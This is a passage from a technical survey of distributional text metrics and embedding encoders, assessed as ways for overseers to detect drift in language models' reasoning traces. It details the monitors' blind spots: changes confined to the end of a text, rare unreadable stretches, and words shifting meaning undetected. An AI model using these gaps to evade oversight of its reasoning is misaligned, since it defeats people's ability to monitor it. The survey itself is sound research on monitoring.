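Most of this work used images. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, applied the nearest-neighbour version to text from Llama-2, Mistral and Pythia models. They embedded 4,000 texts from each of the two distributions with GPT-2 Large, reduced the dimension of the embeddings with principal component analysis, as MAUVE does, and used $k=4$ nearest neighbours.

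Instruction tuning is further training that turns a model that continues text into an assistant. In the main result, tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than untuned ones when continuing web articles from the first ten words. Larger models had higher recall. Tuned and untuned models had similar MAUVE scores, presumably because the gain in precision roughly cancelled the loss in recall.

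The comparison between tuned and untuned Llama-2 models is fairly well controlled because both used the same sampling settings, although only the tuned models received an instruction to continue the text. Comparisons between model families are less well controlled because Pythia used a sampling temperature of 1.0 and Llama-2 used 0.6. A lower temperature makes a model favor its most probable words more strongly.

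In a second task, the models wrote Wikipedia-style biographies from prompts that included examples. Adding more examples raised precision for all the models and restored part of the recall that the tuned models had lost, so prompting could reverse some of the narrowing.

Le Bronnec and colleagues also compared models with each other, using creative texts for which they had no human reference. With Llama-2 70B Chat as the reference, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83, so it wrote almost nothing outside the larger model's range but did not cover all of it. The same method could compare a late checkpoint with an early one.

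To check whether precision measures quality and recall measures variety, the study had GPT-3.5 rate the biographies on both. Each metric correlated with the corresponding rating. This is weak support, because no human readers took part, and the study left the tuned models out of the quality comparison after GPT-3.5 gave them all high marks.

#### Against MAUVE

*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* computed precision and recall separately, but Le Bronnec and colleagues describe that work as toy experiments on small models and decoding methods. They made a more direct comparison, using a mix of world news and sport as the reference. One simulated model wrote only world news, and another wrote about world news, sport, business and technology in equal parts. The two got almost the same MAUVE score, but precision and recall easily distinguished them because the first had low recall and the second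 had low precision.

The full MAUVE curve barely distinguished missing topics from extra ones, doing little better than the area under it. The curve of Sajjadi and colleagues distinguished them clearly, using the same embeddings and the same method of estimating the distributions. The two ends of MAUVE's curve may therefore be hard to interpret in practice.

### Where the measures fail

The literal definition is nearly useless for language models. A model that samples from all its predictions gives every possible text some probability, so its true recall is always 1. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) points out that changing the temperature can't alter the exact values either, because it never reduces a text's probability to zero. The estimates do change, since a sample of 4,000 texts contains hardly any of the very improbable ones, and this inaccuracy is what makes the measures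 useful. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, confirm that the nearest-neighbour estimates respond to how often a model writes each kind of text.

A more serious objection is that precision and recall can be misleading in high dimensions. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) considers real data spread over the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. Points on such a sphere, even nearest neighbours, are usually about $\sqrt2$ times the radius apart. A ball centred on one point and reaching to another covers nearly all the volume inside the sphere and almost nothing outside it. The paper proves that, as the number of dimensions grows, precision approaches 1 and recall approaches 0 for any model inside the sphere, and the reverse for any model outside it, unless the sample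 size grows exponentially too.

The same thing happens with real images. Photographs with contrast reduced to 40% looked washed out but had higher precision than unaltered ones. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed propose computing each measure a second way, with the balls around the other collection, and keeping the lower value. Coverage is one of these second versions and, used alone, has the reverse asymmetry.

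This makes the instruction-tuning result harder to interpret. If tuning pulls a model's embeddings toward the centre of the human ones, precision would rise and recall would fall, as Le Bronnec and colleagues found, whether or not the individual texts got better. They didn't test for this. Reducing the number of dimensions probably helps, but it's unclear how much.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, evaluated six pairs of such measures with simple artificial tests, each with precise pass marks. The table covers the four measures described here. Its last row counts all 30 criteria, some of which repeat a test with a stricter standard.

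| Test | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves properly despite one outlier | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Handles nine of ten kinds of data fading together | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Separates two spheres of different radius | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Finds a large change in one dimension among many | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Settles down by 1,000 data points | fail | fail | fail | fail |
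| Criteria passed, out of 30 | 11 | 18 | 9 | 13 |

Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current measure can establish whether a model is good in absolute terms, only which of two is better, and even that needs care. The failure in the fourth row is the most worrying for reasoning traces. If training removed the articles from every trace and changed nothing else, the difference might occupy only a few of hundreds of dimensions, and the others would mask it. But these tests used numbers drawn from simple distributions, not text. An embedding model might well spread a change in grammar over many dimensions, which would make it easier to detect.

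### Measuring how far outside a text lies

Precision treats a trace just outside human territory and a page of gibberish identically. Wang and colleagues replace it with fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{average distance from a model text to the nearest human text}}{\text{average distance between two random human texts}}\right)$$

In the original example on the line, fidelity is 0.30. If the two strange texts move from 8 and 9 to 18 and 19, fidelity falls to 0.02, while precision stays at 0.6. Their second measure, diversity, uses the transport distance between the two collections. Moving every model text to its nearest human text keeps the distances short, but it may match several model texts to the same human text and leave other human texts with none. Diversity falls as the extra distance needed to spread the model texts across all the human texts grows, and is 0.67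 in the example.

Wang and colleagues tested gradual change by starting with ten topics and replacing them one at a time with unrelated ones. Fidelity fell by about 0.01 with each replacement. On Wikipedia text with missing topics, their measures gave similar results to ordinary precision and recall, so the advantage of the new measures there is mostly theoretical.

Their other experiment is closer to reasoning text. They had OpenAI models write variations on GSM8K problems, with step-by-step solutions, and built seven collections from between 0.1% and 10% of the original problems. Diversity scores rose with the share of original problems used, and correlated at 0.97 with a small Llama model's GSM8K performance after training on each collection. Still, these solutions are short and tidy, unlike exploratory traces. The reference was also machine-written, because human solutions would have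 differed in style as well as variety.

Wang and colleagues tried three clustering methods, but the embeddings of these problems and solutions didn't form distinct clusters under any of them, so they worked with the individual texts. MAUVE's k-means step would still divide such data into clusters, but their borders would probably be somewhat arbitrary.

### Reading the two numbers for reasoning traces

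Precision and recall are informative mainly as changes from a baseline, since two samples of the same human text may score well below 1.

**Precision falls and recall holds.** The model still writes the human kinds of trace but also writes new kinds, such as passages in invented shorthand. Precision falls roughly in proportion to how common the new text is. If 1% of traces are gibberish, it drops by at most 0.01. In Le Bronnec and colleagues' experiments, drawing a new set of model texts changed precision by about 0.005, so a drop of 0.01 would be barely detectable, while 10% gibberish would be obvious. Computing precision also produces a list of the texts outside every ball, which an overseer can read. However, a trace with one unreadable sentence may still fall inside a ball and so not be listed.

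**If recall falls while precision holds or rises**, the model is producing a narrower range of text. In the extreme case, a model that recites one flawless human solution to each question would have precision close to 1. Coverage should be checked too, since recall may not fall until the narrowing is almost complete.

Precision and recall can both fall because the model has replaced human kinds of trace with others, as it would if shorthand became its normal way of writing. They can also both fall because something has shifted all the embeddings together, such as much longer traces or a different mix of questions. Once the collections no longer overlap, both numbers are zero and can't reflect further drift, though fidelity still can.

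Precision can also fall while recall rises, either because the text has become more varied or because a few pieces of gibberish have enormous balls around them. Gibberish is the likelier explanation if coverage hasn't risen too. If a familiar word slowly takes on a new meaning, as "watchers" did in o3's traces, there may be no pattern in precision and recall at all, because every trace can stay inside a ball around a human text.

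## What the embedding model keeps and discards

All of these measures work on vectors and never on the texts themselves. Suppose an embedding model, or encoder, gave every text the same vector as a copy of it with all the articles deleted. A language model could then stop writing "a" and "the" altogether without changing any score. If $\phi(P)$ is the distribution of vectors that the encoder $\phi$ produces for texts from $P$, then for any distance $D$

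$$\phi(P)=\phi(Q)\;\Rightarrow\; D\big(\phi(P),\phi(Q)\big)=0$$

As with clusters, $\mathrm{KL}(\phi(P)\,\|\,\phi(Q)) \le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, so an encoder can hide a difference between two collections but can't add one.

Real encoders rarely erase anything completely. Kornhardt and colleagues cite a proof that a GPT-style model almost surely gives different texts different final vectors. In practice, the problem is that some differences change the vectors very little. Suppose vectors vary by topic with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction, and missing articles shift them by 0.1 along another. Topic then accounts for nearly all the distance between any two vectors, and k-means will cluster the texts by topic. A classifier trained to detect the 0.1 shift might still find it, but the shift has almost no effect on a general-purpose distance.

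### Encoders that agree on rankings and disagree on errors

In a 2021 paper, Pillutla and colleagues tested whether MAUVE depends on the encoder by replacing GPT-2 with RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The two versions ranked the GPT-2 text almost identically (rank correlation 0.993), which the researchers took as evidence that MAUVE is robust to the choice of encoder.

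Two encoders can easily agree on a ranking of text generators, because weak generators tend to make more errors of every kind. Suppose three generators make grammatical errors in 1%, 5% and 20% of their texts, and contradict themselves in 2%, 10% and 40%. An encoder that detects only grammatical errors and one that detects only contradictions will rank the three identically. But a fourth generator, with perfect grammar and contradictions in half its texts, would rank first with the grammar encoder and last with the other. Drift could easily be this uneven, since a model may start to drop articles or misuse a few words while the rest of its writing stays the same.

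In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) computed MAUVE with GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, an encoder trained to spot words that another model had swapped into a text. On the eight GPT-2 settings from 2021, the rank correlation with human ratings of human-likeness was 0.952 with GPT-2, 0.929 with RoBERTa and 0.976 with ELECTRA. The three versions' rankings therefore differ only by a few swaps between neighbouring settings, but their scores changed very differently in response to specific errors.

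### Errors at the start, middle and end

He et al. took 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of up to 256 tokens and used half as the reference. In each paragraph of the other half, they either shuffled ten consecutive tokens, about 4% of the text, or replaced them with random tokens. The table gives the resulting MAUVE scores.

| Damage to ten tokens | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
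| Random tokens at the start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Random tokens in the middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Random tokens at the end | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Shuffled at the start | 0.916 | 0.342 | 0.044 |
| Shuffled in the middle | 0.943 | 0.603 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled at the end | 0.020 | 0.242 | 0.041 |

With GPT-2 features, the standard choice, random tokens lowered the score by 1.3% at the start of the text, 6.5% in the middle and 99.4% at the end. With RoBERTa features, they lowered it by about 90% or more in all three positions, while shuffling lowered it by only 38% to 75%.

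The cause is that MAUVE's vector is GPT-2's internal state at the last token of the text. GPT-2 uses that state to predict the next word, and nearby words usually predict it best. He et al. also looked at attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on other tokens. GPT-2's attention was mostly on the tokens just before the current one, while RoBERTa's went to particular tokens anywhere in the paragraph. They examined only two paragraphs, but the pattern fits the scores.

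The last token itself may matter as much as the few before it. The undamaged paragraphs all ended with a complete sentence, so nearly always with a full stop. Damaging the final ten tokens usually replaced that full stop, which alone could explain part of the 99% drop. Reasoning traces often end with a stock phrase that announces the answer, so their GPT-2 features might mainly reflect that phrase.

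Using a different distance helps only a little. Kornhardt and colleagues applied a sliced transport distance to GPT-2's last-token vectors. The distance was 0.97 for undamaged text, 2.55 with random tokens at the start, 3.75 with them in the middle and 23.92 with them at the end. It therefore detected damage at the start, which MAUVE almost missed, but damage at the end increased it about 14.5 times as much.

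### Human text without its small words

The finding that deleting articles ("a", "an" and "the") hardly affects cluster-based scores comes from an experiment that tested several alterations. Pimentel and colleagues split 5,000 human-written web texts in half, kept one half as the reference and altered the other. They used GPT-2 XL as the encoder. On all five divergences they computed, human text with every article removed was closer to the reference than text generated by GPT-2 XL. Cutting every text to a third of its length changed the scores more than removing the articles did.

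Removing all stopwords (common function words such as "that", "so" and the articles) had a drastic effect, and so did shuffling all the words in each text. Clipped reasoning lies somewhere between these cases. With these features, a score might stay flat while a model stops using articles, then fall quickly once it has dropped most function words, so the plot would show a sudden change even though the writing had changed steadily.

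Pimentel and colleagues also swapped the first halves of texts in the collection, so that each text changed subject partway through. The divergences rose, even though the endings were intact. GPT-2's last state therefore carries some information about the first half, enough to reveal a complete change of subject but apparently not ten odd tokens.

ELECTRA behaves almost in the opposite way. When He and colleagues removed articles or prepositions, MAUVE scores with ELECTRA features fell so sharply that they thought the metric needed recalibrating. This sensitivity might be a fault in a measure of quality, but an overseer who wants early warning of clipped writing would probably welcome it. Of the three encoders, only ELECTRA consistently gave lower scores as more sentences changed places within a paragraph.

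Clustering can also discard information that the encoder kept. Pimentel and colleagues labelled each cluster with the most common category among its texts and used the labels to predict the category of new texts. With enough clusters, those fitted to general web text predicted whether a review was positive, but they did poorly at predicting a text's author or topic. Clusters fitted to the labelled collections predicted author and topic reasonably well, so the embeddings did contain that information. If clusters are fitted to web text and fixed in advance so that checkpoints can share them, they may therefore miss differences in style between checkpoints.

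### Damage compared with a harmless paraphrase

A measure must be selective as well as sensitive, meaning that damage to the text should move it further than harmless rewriting does. Training will change the wording of traces in many ways that don't matter, so an encoder that reacts strongly to everything is no use. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of selectivity.

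They started with 500 human passages of 100 to 400 words, from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit, and damaged copies of them in nine ways. For four of these, a language model rewrote up to three sentences per passage so that they contradicted another sentence, reversed cause and effect, broke the flow of the argument or went off topic. In one broken transition, the passage mentions that "the moon is made of green cheese." For the other five, they used simple rules to reorder sentences, shuffle the words within sentences, repeat sentences, replace sentences with ones from other human documents, or replace them with ones from diffusion models (which write a whole text at once by gradually removing noise). As a control, the language model also paraphrased up to three sentences per passage without changing their meaning.

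Each number in the table is the distance from a separate collection of human text, in standard deviations above the average distance between two samples of human text. Bold marks damage that scored reliably higher than the paraphrase. The MAUVE columns use the frontier integral, so higher means further from human text in every column.

| Change to the passages | MAUVE, GPT-2 | MAUVE, ELECTRA | Fréchet, BERT | MMD, MiniLM | CHORD |
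|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 27.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 6.0 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 23.1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | **25.6** |
| Contradiction | 27.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | **84.3** |
| Broken transition | 21.0 | 3.7 | 0.8 | **33.3** | **331** |
| Off-topic sentences | 18.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 | **4.9** | **79.7** |
| Sentences reordered | 24.5 | **13.7** | 1.0 | −0.3 | **358** |
| Words shuffled | 1.1 | **72.5** | **9.7** | 0.4 | **740** |
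| Sentences repeated | **56.5** | **89.7** | **60.7** | **18.9** | **857** |
| Diffusion-model sentences mixed in | **35.8** | **81.2** | **24.5** | **69.5** | **1,150** |
| Other documents mixed in | **44.9** | **76.2** | **12.5** | **62.5** | **1,082** |

With GPT-2 features (first column), a harmless paraphrase moved the score as far as a contradiction, while shuffling the words inside every sentence hardly moved it. The paraphrase scored 27.8 even though the language model had rewritten only one sentence per passage, so the score doesn't track how much text changed. It may reflect something that all the model-edited passages share, perhaps in how they end. If shuffling left the final full stops in place, its score of 1.1 would also fit with these features depending heavily on the last token. A trivial change to the closing phrase of a reasoning trace might then move the score more than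 thousands of garbled words before it.

MiniLM, a small encoder built to capture the meaning of sentences, detected broken transitions and changes of topic but barely responded to scrambled word order. Ignoring surface wording is useful in encoders built for search or similarity, which is why the meaning embeddings in *emb-diversity* couldn't separate human essays from machine-written ones, though style embeddings could.

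#### Swapping encoders and distances

The last column is the paper's own measure, CHORD. It puts each passage into a prompt that asks Qwen3.5-27B, a large language model, to sum up the passage in one word, "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas". CHORD uses the model's internal state at the end of the prompt as the passage's vector, rather than the word, and compares the two sets of vectors by MMD with a Gaussian kernel.

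CHORD differs from MAUVE in both its encoder and its distance, so Liu and colleagues tested each of four encoders with each of four distances. Of nine kinds of damage, GPT-2 features with CHORD's distance detected three, while prompted Qwen features with MAUVE's clustering detected all nine. Across the 16 pairs, changing the encoder mattered far more than changing the distance, which mainly affected how many texts the test needed. This is the clearest evidence that the encoder sets the limit on what these measures can detect.

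The result is weaker evidence for CHORD itself, because the same researchers designed the measure and the test, and the prompt names the property that the test damages. The language model that edited the passages also belonged to the same family as the encoder, although CHORD did at least as well when a Mistral model edited them. The table shows results only for the heaviest damage. With one altered sentence per passage, CHORD no longer detected reversals of cause and effect.

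A newer encoder isn't enough without the right prompt or training. Liu and colleagues tried three recent embedding models of seven to eight billion parameters, each with and without an instruction about coherence. None detected reversed cause and effect, and they detected contradictions only with some instructions. Reversals and contradictions are hard to detect because they keep nearly all the vocabulary and grammar of the original. A familiar word that slowly takes on a new meaning, as "watchers" did in o3's traces, also leaves the vocabulary and grammar nearly unchanged, so general-purpose embeddings would probably miss that too.

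Detection also depends on which encoder layer the embeddings come from. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, only the five cruder kinds of damage were detectable in the early layers, while all nine were detectable from layer 38 onward.

#### Choosing the property in the prompt

Changing the prompt changes what the vectors emphasise. A grammar prompt did about as well as the coherence prompt on shuffled, repeated and mixed-in text, but much worse on contradictions. In a small additional experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced some safe answers in a collection of assistant responses with unsafe ones. CHORD detected the change when unsafe answers made up 5% of the collection, and a safety prompt widened the margin. Someone overseeing reasoning traces might likewise use a prompt about whether words carry their usual meanings, though no one seems to have tested one.

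Prompting works only if the encoder can follow the prompt. With the coherence prompt, GPT-2 XL detected 2 of 40 combinations of damage and severity, and in 27 it reacted more strongly to the harmless paraphrase than to the damage.

A simpler way to use a large model is to ask it for a rating. When Liu and colleagues had the same Qwen model rate each passage's coherence from 0 to 10, the average ratings revealed all nine kinds of damage. They conclude that CHORD separates damaged text from human text more strongly, since a contradiction scored 84.3 with CHORD and 16.2 with the ratings. But the harmless paraphrase scored 6.0 with CHORD and only 0.3 with the ratings, so the ratings did better when damage is measured relative to harmless rewriting. The ratings also show which passages are at fault.

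An embedding distance is most useful for detecting changes that nobody thought to look for. The more the prompt steers the vectors toward one chosen property, the more the distance becomes an indirect way of rating the text on that property.

### Last token or average

The obvious remedy for GPT-2's dependence on the end of a text is mean pooling, which averages the states at all $L$ tokens:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i$$

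For GPT-2, averaging the token embeddings is clearly better than using only the last token. With GPT-2 Large, Liu and colleagues detected 24 of the 40 combinations using averages and 8 using the last token. The last token was reliably more sensitive to the paraphrase than to the damage in 17 cases, while the averages never were.

Averages can use up MAUVE's range very quickly, though. Kornhardt and colleagues inserted a meaningless marker between the words of human web text and computed MAUVE both ways:

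| Markers per 100 words | Last token | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| 5 | 0.789 | 0.471 |
| 10 | 0.656 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 0.456 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.012 |

With averages, the score is nearly at MAUVE's floor at 10 markers per 100 words, so it barely drops further for text with ten times as many. The Fréchet distance between the same averages would have no such floor.

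Averaging token embeddings doesn't reliably produce the fast early response that would help detect gradual drift. At one marker per 100 words, the last-token score had fallen further than the averaged score. When Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled words instead, both scores were still above 0.95 with 5% of the words out of place. At 10%, the last-token score was 0.84 and the averaged score was 0.82.

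A second drawback grows with length. If $m$ of a text's $L$ tokens are strange and their vectors lie a distance $\delta$ from where ordinary ones would be, the average moves by

$$\frac{m}{L}\,\delta$$

When an embedding averages token states, strange tokens shift it in proportion to their share of the text, ignoring any effect they have on the states of their neighbours. Twenty strange tokens make up 4% of a 500-token text but only 0.1% of a 20,000-token trace. If the strangeness is spread evenly, as when a model drops articles throughout, the number of strange tokens grows with the length of the text and the shift stays the same. Averaging is therefore much better suited to detecting pervasive changes in style than a single unreadable stretch.

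Liu and colleagues tested how position affects several kinds of vector by inserting one off-topic sentence at the start, middle or end of a passage, with Qwen3.5-9B as the encoder. The average was equally sensitive to the sentence at all three positions, but only because it hardly separated any of them from the paraphrase. The plain last-token state was 16.4 times as sensitive to the sentence at the end as at the start. This ratio fell to 1.7 with the coherence prompt and 2.3 with a generic request for a one-word summary. A question after the text seems to make the model gather information from the whole passage into its final state.

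Another option is to feed the text in twice, so that every token in the second copy has the whole text before it. Kornhardt and colleagues tried this with OLMo2 1B, using the second copy's token vectors in SOL. With one copy, damage near the start of the text raised the distance by 88% and damage near the end raised it by 4%. With two copies, the increases were 59% and 118%, so the imbalance shrank but reversed direction. Repeating the text also changed the sampling temperature at which GPT-2 text came out closest to human writing, from 0.9 to 1.3.

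### Traces longer than the encoder can read

GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA accept 512. Researchers usually truncate longer texts, and in most of their experiments Liu and colleagues used only the first 512 tokens, even with encoders that accept more. A cut at 1,024 tokens would keep about 3% of the longest traces that DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write early in its training, and a last-token vector would mostly reflect the text just before the cut. Truncation would also remove the late passages, where DeepSeek V3.2's writing is most terse.

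The length at which texts are cut can change the results even for short texts. Liu and colleagues computed MAUVE with GPT-2 features for human web text and six text generators at five different cut lengths. The diffusion-based generator ELF-L scored 0.73 when texts were cut at 384 tokens and 0.06 when they were cut at 512. Its texts were about twice as long as the others', which may have contributed to the drop, but the two GPT-2 models also rose from the bottom two places to fourth and fifth. The human text scored 0.94 or 0.95 at every cut length, so a check that used only human text would have missed the problem.

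The sensitivity to length may also explain why two papers disagree about how well MAUVE matches the human ratings from 2021. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.21 between human-likeness and MAUVE with GPT-2 features, which they link to text length, and 0.90 with ELECTRA features. Kornhardt and colleagues also truncated texts at 256 tokens and used GPT-2 features, but their worst-case correlation was 0.881. The gap presumably comes from differences in how the two groups prepared the texts. A measure this sensitive to preparation needs careful handling when traces get longer during training.

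#### Windows, sentences and long inputs

Dividing a trace into windows of, say, 500 tokens and embedding each one separately covers the whole trace. In a trace of 20,000 tokens, an unreadable stretch of 100 is 0.5% of the trace but a fifth of one window, so it should move that window's vector much further than it would move a vector for the whole trace. But if one trace in ten contains such a stretch, only about one window in 400 does, and MAUVE barely responds to rare events. Windows may work better with precision, which lists the individual texts that fall outside the region human texts occupy.

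Long traces also produce more windows than short ones, so they get more weight unless each trace contributes the same number. Windows from one trace tend to resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand separate texts. Comparing openings with other openings would also be sensible, since many traces start by restating the problem.

Embedding each sentence separately should make a fragment such as "Ear illusions" stand out, but it loses most of what makes a trace strange when the strangeness depends on context. "The total cost of the dog is $100" looks ordinary without the question about the groomer, and a repeated sentence looks normal both times. Software that splits text into sentences also relies on punctuation, which clipped notes and equations often lack.

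The third option is an encoder that can take in the whole trace, such as a large model with a prompt at the end. In principle, this preserves the context. Liu and colleagues tested nothing longer than 1,024 tokens, so it is unclear whether a single vector can usefully summarise 20,000 tokens full of false starts. Large encoders are also slow. At the speeds they measured on a single H200 graphics card, Qwen3.5-27B would take about five hours per checkpoint to process 5,000 traces of 20,000 tokens, and probably more because attention gets slower on long inputs. GPT-2 Large could process the same text in windows in about 14 minutes. A two-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained to imitate the large encoder would need about 35 minutes, and it also detected all nine kinds of damage.

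For now, embedding the text in windows seems safest, because each window stays within the lengths on which researchers have tested these encoders. This method can't detect a contradiction between page 2 and page 20, but nobody has shown that another method can.

### Numbers and notation

All of these tests used ordinary prose. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing mathematics. They measured how varied short, tidy solutions to GSM8K problems were, but not how strange they were.

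Another experiment by Liu and colleagues gives limited evidence of how well embeddings capture numbers. They gave each encoder a passage and a short answer to a question about it, and in some answers they changed one number, swapped one name or flipped a negation. With a prompt that contained both the passage and the answer, Qwen3.5-27B put the answers with a wrong number 259 standard deviations from the correct ones. GPT-2's last-token features put them 4.9 standard deviations away, and BERT's averaged features put them 10 away.

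Some drifted notation differs from normal notation as little as a wrong number differs from the right one, although a wrong number isn't drift in itself. The small model that wrote "2 - 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25 only swapped the two numbers. The swap might change GPT-2 or BERT features slightly, but in a whole trace, the differences between problems would probably hide that change.

Liu and colleagues' method would apply fairly directly to reasoning text. One could take human worked solutions, split them into four groups, and delete the articles from the first, scatter the word "disclaim" through the second, reverse the subtractions in the third, and harmlessly paraphrase the fourth. An encoder that can't separate the first three groups from the fourth is unlikely to detect the same changes when training introduces them gradually.

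## Sample size, number of clusters and noise

Two samples from the same distribution can have a MAUVE score below 1, because they fill the clusters slightly differently by chance and these differences lower the score just as real ones do. The size of this effect depends mainly on how many texts each cluster holds, so a score is hard to interpret without the sample size and the number of clusters.

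### Too few clusters or too many

MAUVE is useful only when the number of clusters is greater than one and less than the number of texts. A single cluster would make every collection match every other, so MAUVE would always be 1. If every text had its own cluster, no two collections would match and MAUVE would always be at its minimum.

Liu, Pillutla and colleagues (2021), in *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models*, put a bound on the error of the frontier integral. (This is a different Liu from the one behind CHORD.) With $n$ texts on each side and $k$ clusters, the average error is at most

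$$C\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}+\frac{k}{n}\right)\log n+\frac1k\right]$$

where $C$ is a constant that they leave unspecified. If we ignore the slowly growing logarithm, the error is of order $\sqrt{k/n}+k/n+1/k$.

The term $\sqrt{k/n}$ comes from sampling error. If a cluster's true share is $p$, its share in a sample is typically off by about $\sqrt{p/n}$, and these errors add up to at most $\sqrt{k/n}$ over all the clusters. The total is largest when the clusters are equal in size and can be much smaller when a few clusters hold most of the text.

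The term $k/n$ covers clusters that exist in the full distribution but contain no text from the sample.

The last term, $1/k$, accounts for differences between the two distributions that are hidden inside clusters. Liu and colleagues prove that some way of dividing up the texts has an error this small. The one they construct groups texts by how much more probable they are under one distribution than under the other. Nobody knows those probabilities for real text, and k-means doesn't use them, so the error with k-means may be far larger than $1/k$.

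When the measure misses differences between two collections of text, they look closer than they are, while small samples usually make them look further apart. These errors can cancel by chance, so a plausible score is not evidence that either error is small.

The table gives the three terms for 5,000 texts on each side, without the constant or the logarithm.

| Clusters | √(k/n) | k/n | 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
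| 17 | 0.058 | 0.003 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 500 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.002 |
| 5,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0002 |

The first and last terms balance when $k$ is about $n^{1/3}$, which is 17 here. Liu and colleagues tried several rules for choosing $k$ with k-means on simple two-dimensional data, and $n^{1/3}$ clearly worked best with 10,000 or more points. MAUVE usually uses 500 clusters, about 30 times as many as this rule gives here.

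That doesn't make 500 clusters wrong. The theory gives only the rate at which $k$ should grow, because the constant is unknown, and text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions instead of two. With only 17 clusters, k-means would probably sort reasoning traces by broad type of problem and hide almost any change in how the model writes. Liu and colleagues used 2,048 clusters in one of their tests on text, which had 10,000 continuations from a small GPT-2 model. When they varied the number of clusters on that text, the error didn't grow at the rate the bound predicts. The bound explains the trade-off well enough, but it can't be used to choose a specific $k$.

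### Missing mass and smoothing

Missing mass is the total probability of the clusters that a sample missed. If all $k$ clusters are equally common, it averages about $e^{-n/k}$ for a sample of $n$ texts. That is 0.005% with ten texts per cluster and 37% with one. Real clusters vary in size, and samples miss the rare ones more often, so the figure at ten texts per cluster will be higher in practice.

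The Good-Turing estimate uses the share of human texts that are alone in their cluster to estimate how much human writing the sample doesn't cover. If 50 of 5,000 human texts are the only human text in their cluster, about 1% of human writing probably falls in clusters with no sampled human text. Model text in those clusters looks inhuman even though people occasionally write that way.

Add-constant smoothing removes the empty clusters by adding a small number $b$ to every count. A cluster with $N_j$ human texts then gets the share

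$$\hat P_b(j)=\frac{N_j+b}{n+kb}$$

The version of MAUVE that adds 0.5 to each count uses this formula with $b=\tfrac12$.

Smoothing pulls both histograms toward equal shares in every cluster, which shrinks real differences between them along with chance ones. With 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, every difference shrinks to 5,000/5,250, or 95%, of its original size. With 5,000 clusters, it shrinks to 67%. The distortion is worst when the true cluster sizes are very uneven.

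Liu and colleagues compared four smoothing methods with plain counts and found that smoothing generally reduced the error, especially when there were nearly as many clusters as texts. They suggest $b=\tfrac12$ as a rule of thumb because it works well in that case and does little harm in others. At ten texts per cluster, though, most of the noise comes from random variation in the counts of non-empty clusters, and smoothing leaves most of that noise in place.

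### What two samples of the same text score

The null score is the score of two samples from the same human text. A short calculation gives a rough value, which doesn't come from the published work on MAUVE.

Take two independent samples of $n$ texts and $k$ fixed clusters, where cluster $j$ has true share $p_j$. The two observed shares differ by some amount $d_j$, which averages zero and has variance $2p_j(1-p_j)/n$. When the differences are small, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the histograms is close to

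$$\frac18\sum_j\frac{d_j^2}{p_j}$$

Replacing each $d_j^2$ by its average gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{JSD}]\approx\frac18\sum_j\frac{2(1-p_j)}{n}=\frac{k-1}{4n}$$

The answer depends only on $k$ and $n$, not on the shares. The same steps give about $(k-1)/3n$ for the frontier integral.

A common choice is one cluster for every ten texts on each side, $k=n/10$. The divergence is then about 1/40, or 0.025, however large $n$ becomes, because the number of clusters grows with the number of texts and each cluster stays as noisy as before.

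At mixture $\lambda$, the two errors are about $0.1\lambda^2$ and $0.1(1-\lambda)^2$. With $c=5$, the area under the resulting curve, which is the MAUVE score, is 0.966. The approximation slightly understates the divergence when clusters are this small, so the true score should be a little lower, around 0.96.

He et al. provide a check using undamaged Wikipedia paragraphs, with 1,000 on each side. With GPT-2 features, $n/10 = 100$ clusters and $c=5$, the score was 0.961, with a standard deviation of 0.007 over five runs. RoBERTa and ELECTRA gave scores less than 0.01 higher, which is consistent with a formula that doesn't involve the encoder.

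The calculation assumes fixed clusters, while MAUVE fits k-means to the same texts it then counts, but this difference barely changes the average null score. K-means clusters the pooled texts without using information about which side each came from. If someone divides the pool at random, as He and colleagues did, each cluster's texts are therefore still split between the sides by chance.

Fitting the clusters to only one side, for example to the human reference so that every checkpoint can share them, biases the comparison. The centres follow accidental clumps in that sample, so a fresh human sample will match it less well than it should. Fitting the shared clusters to a third set of human texts avoids the problem.

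The table shows approximate null scores for a fixed number of clusters and for one that grows with the sample.

| Texts on each side | 100 clusters | n/10 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | 0.97 |
| 20,000 | 0.9999 | 0.97 |

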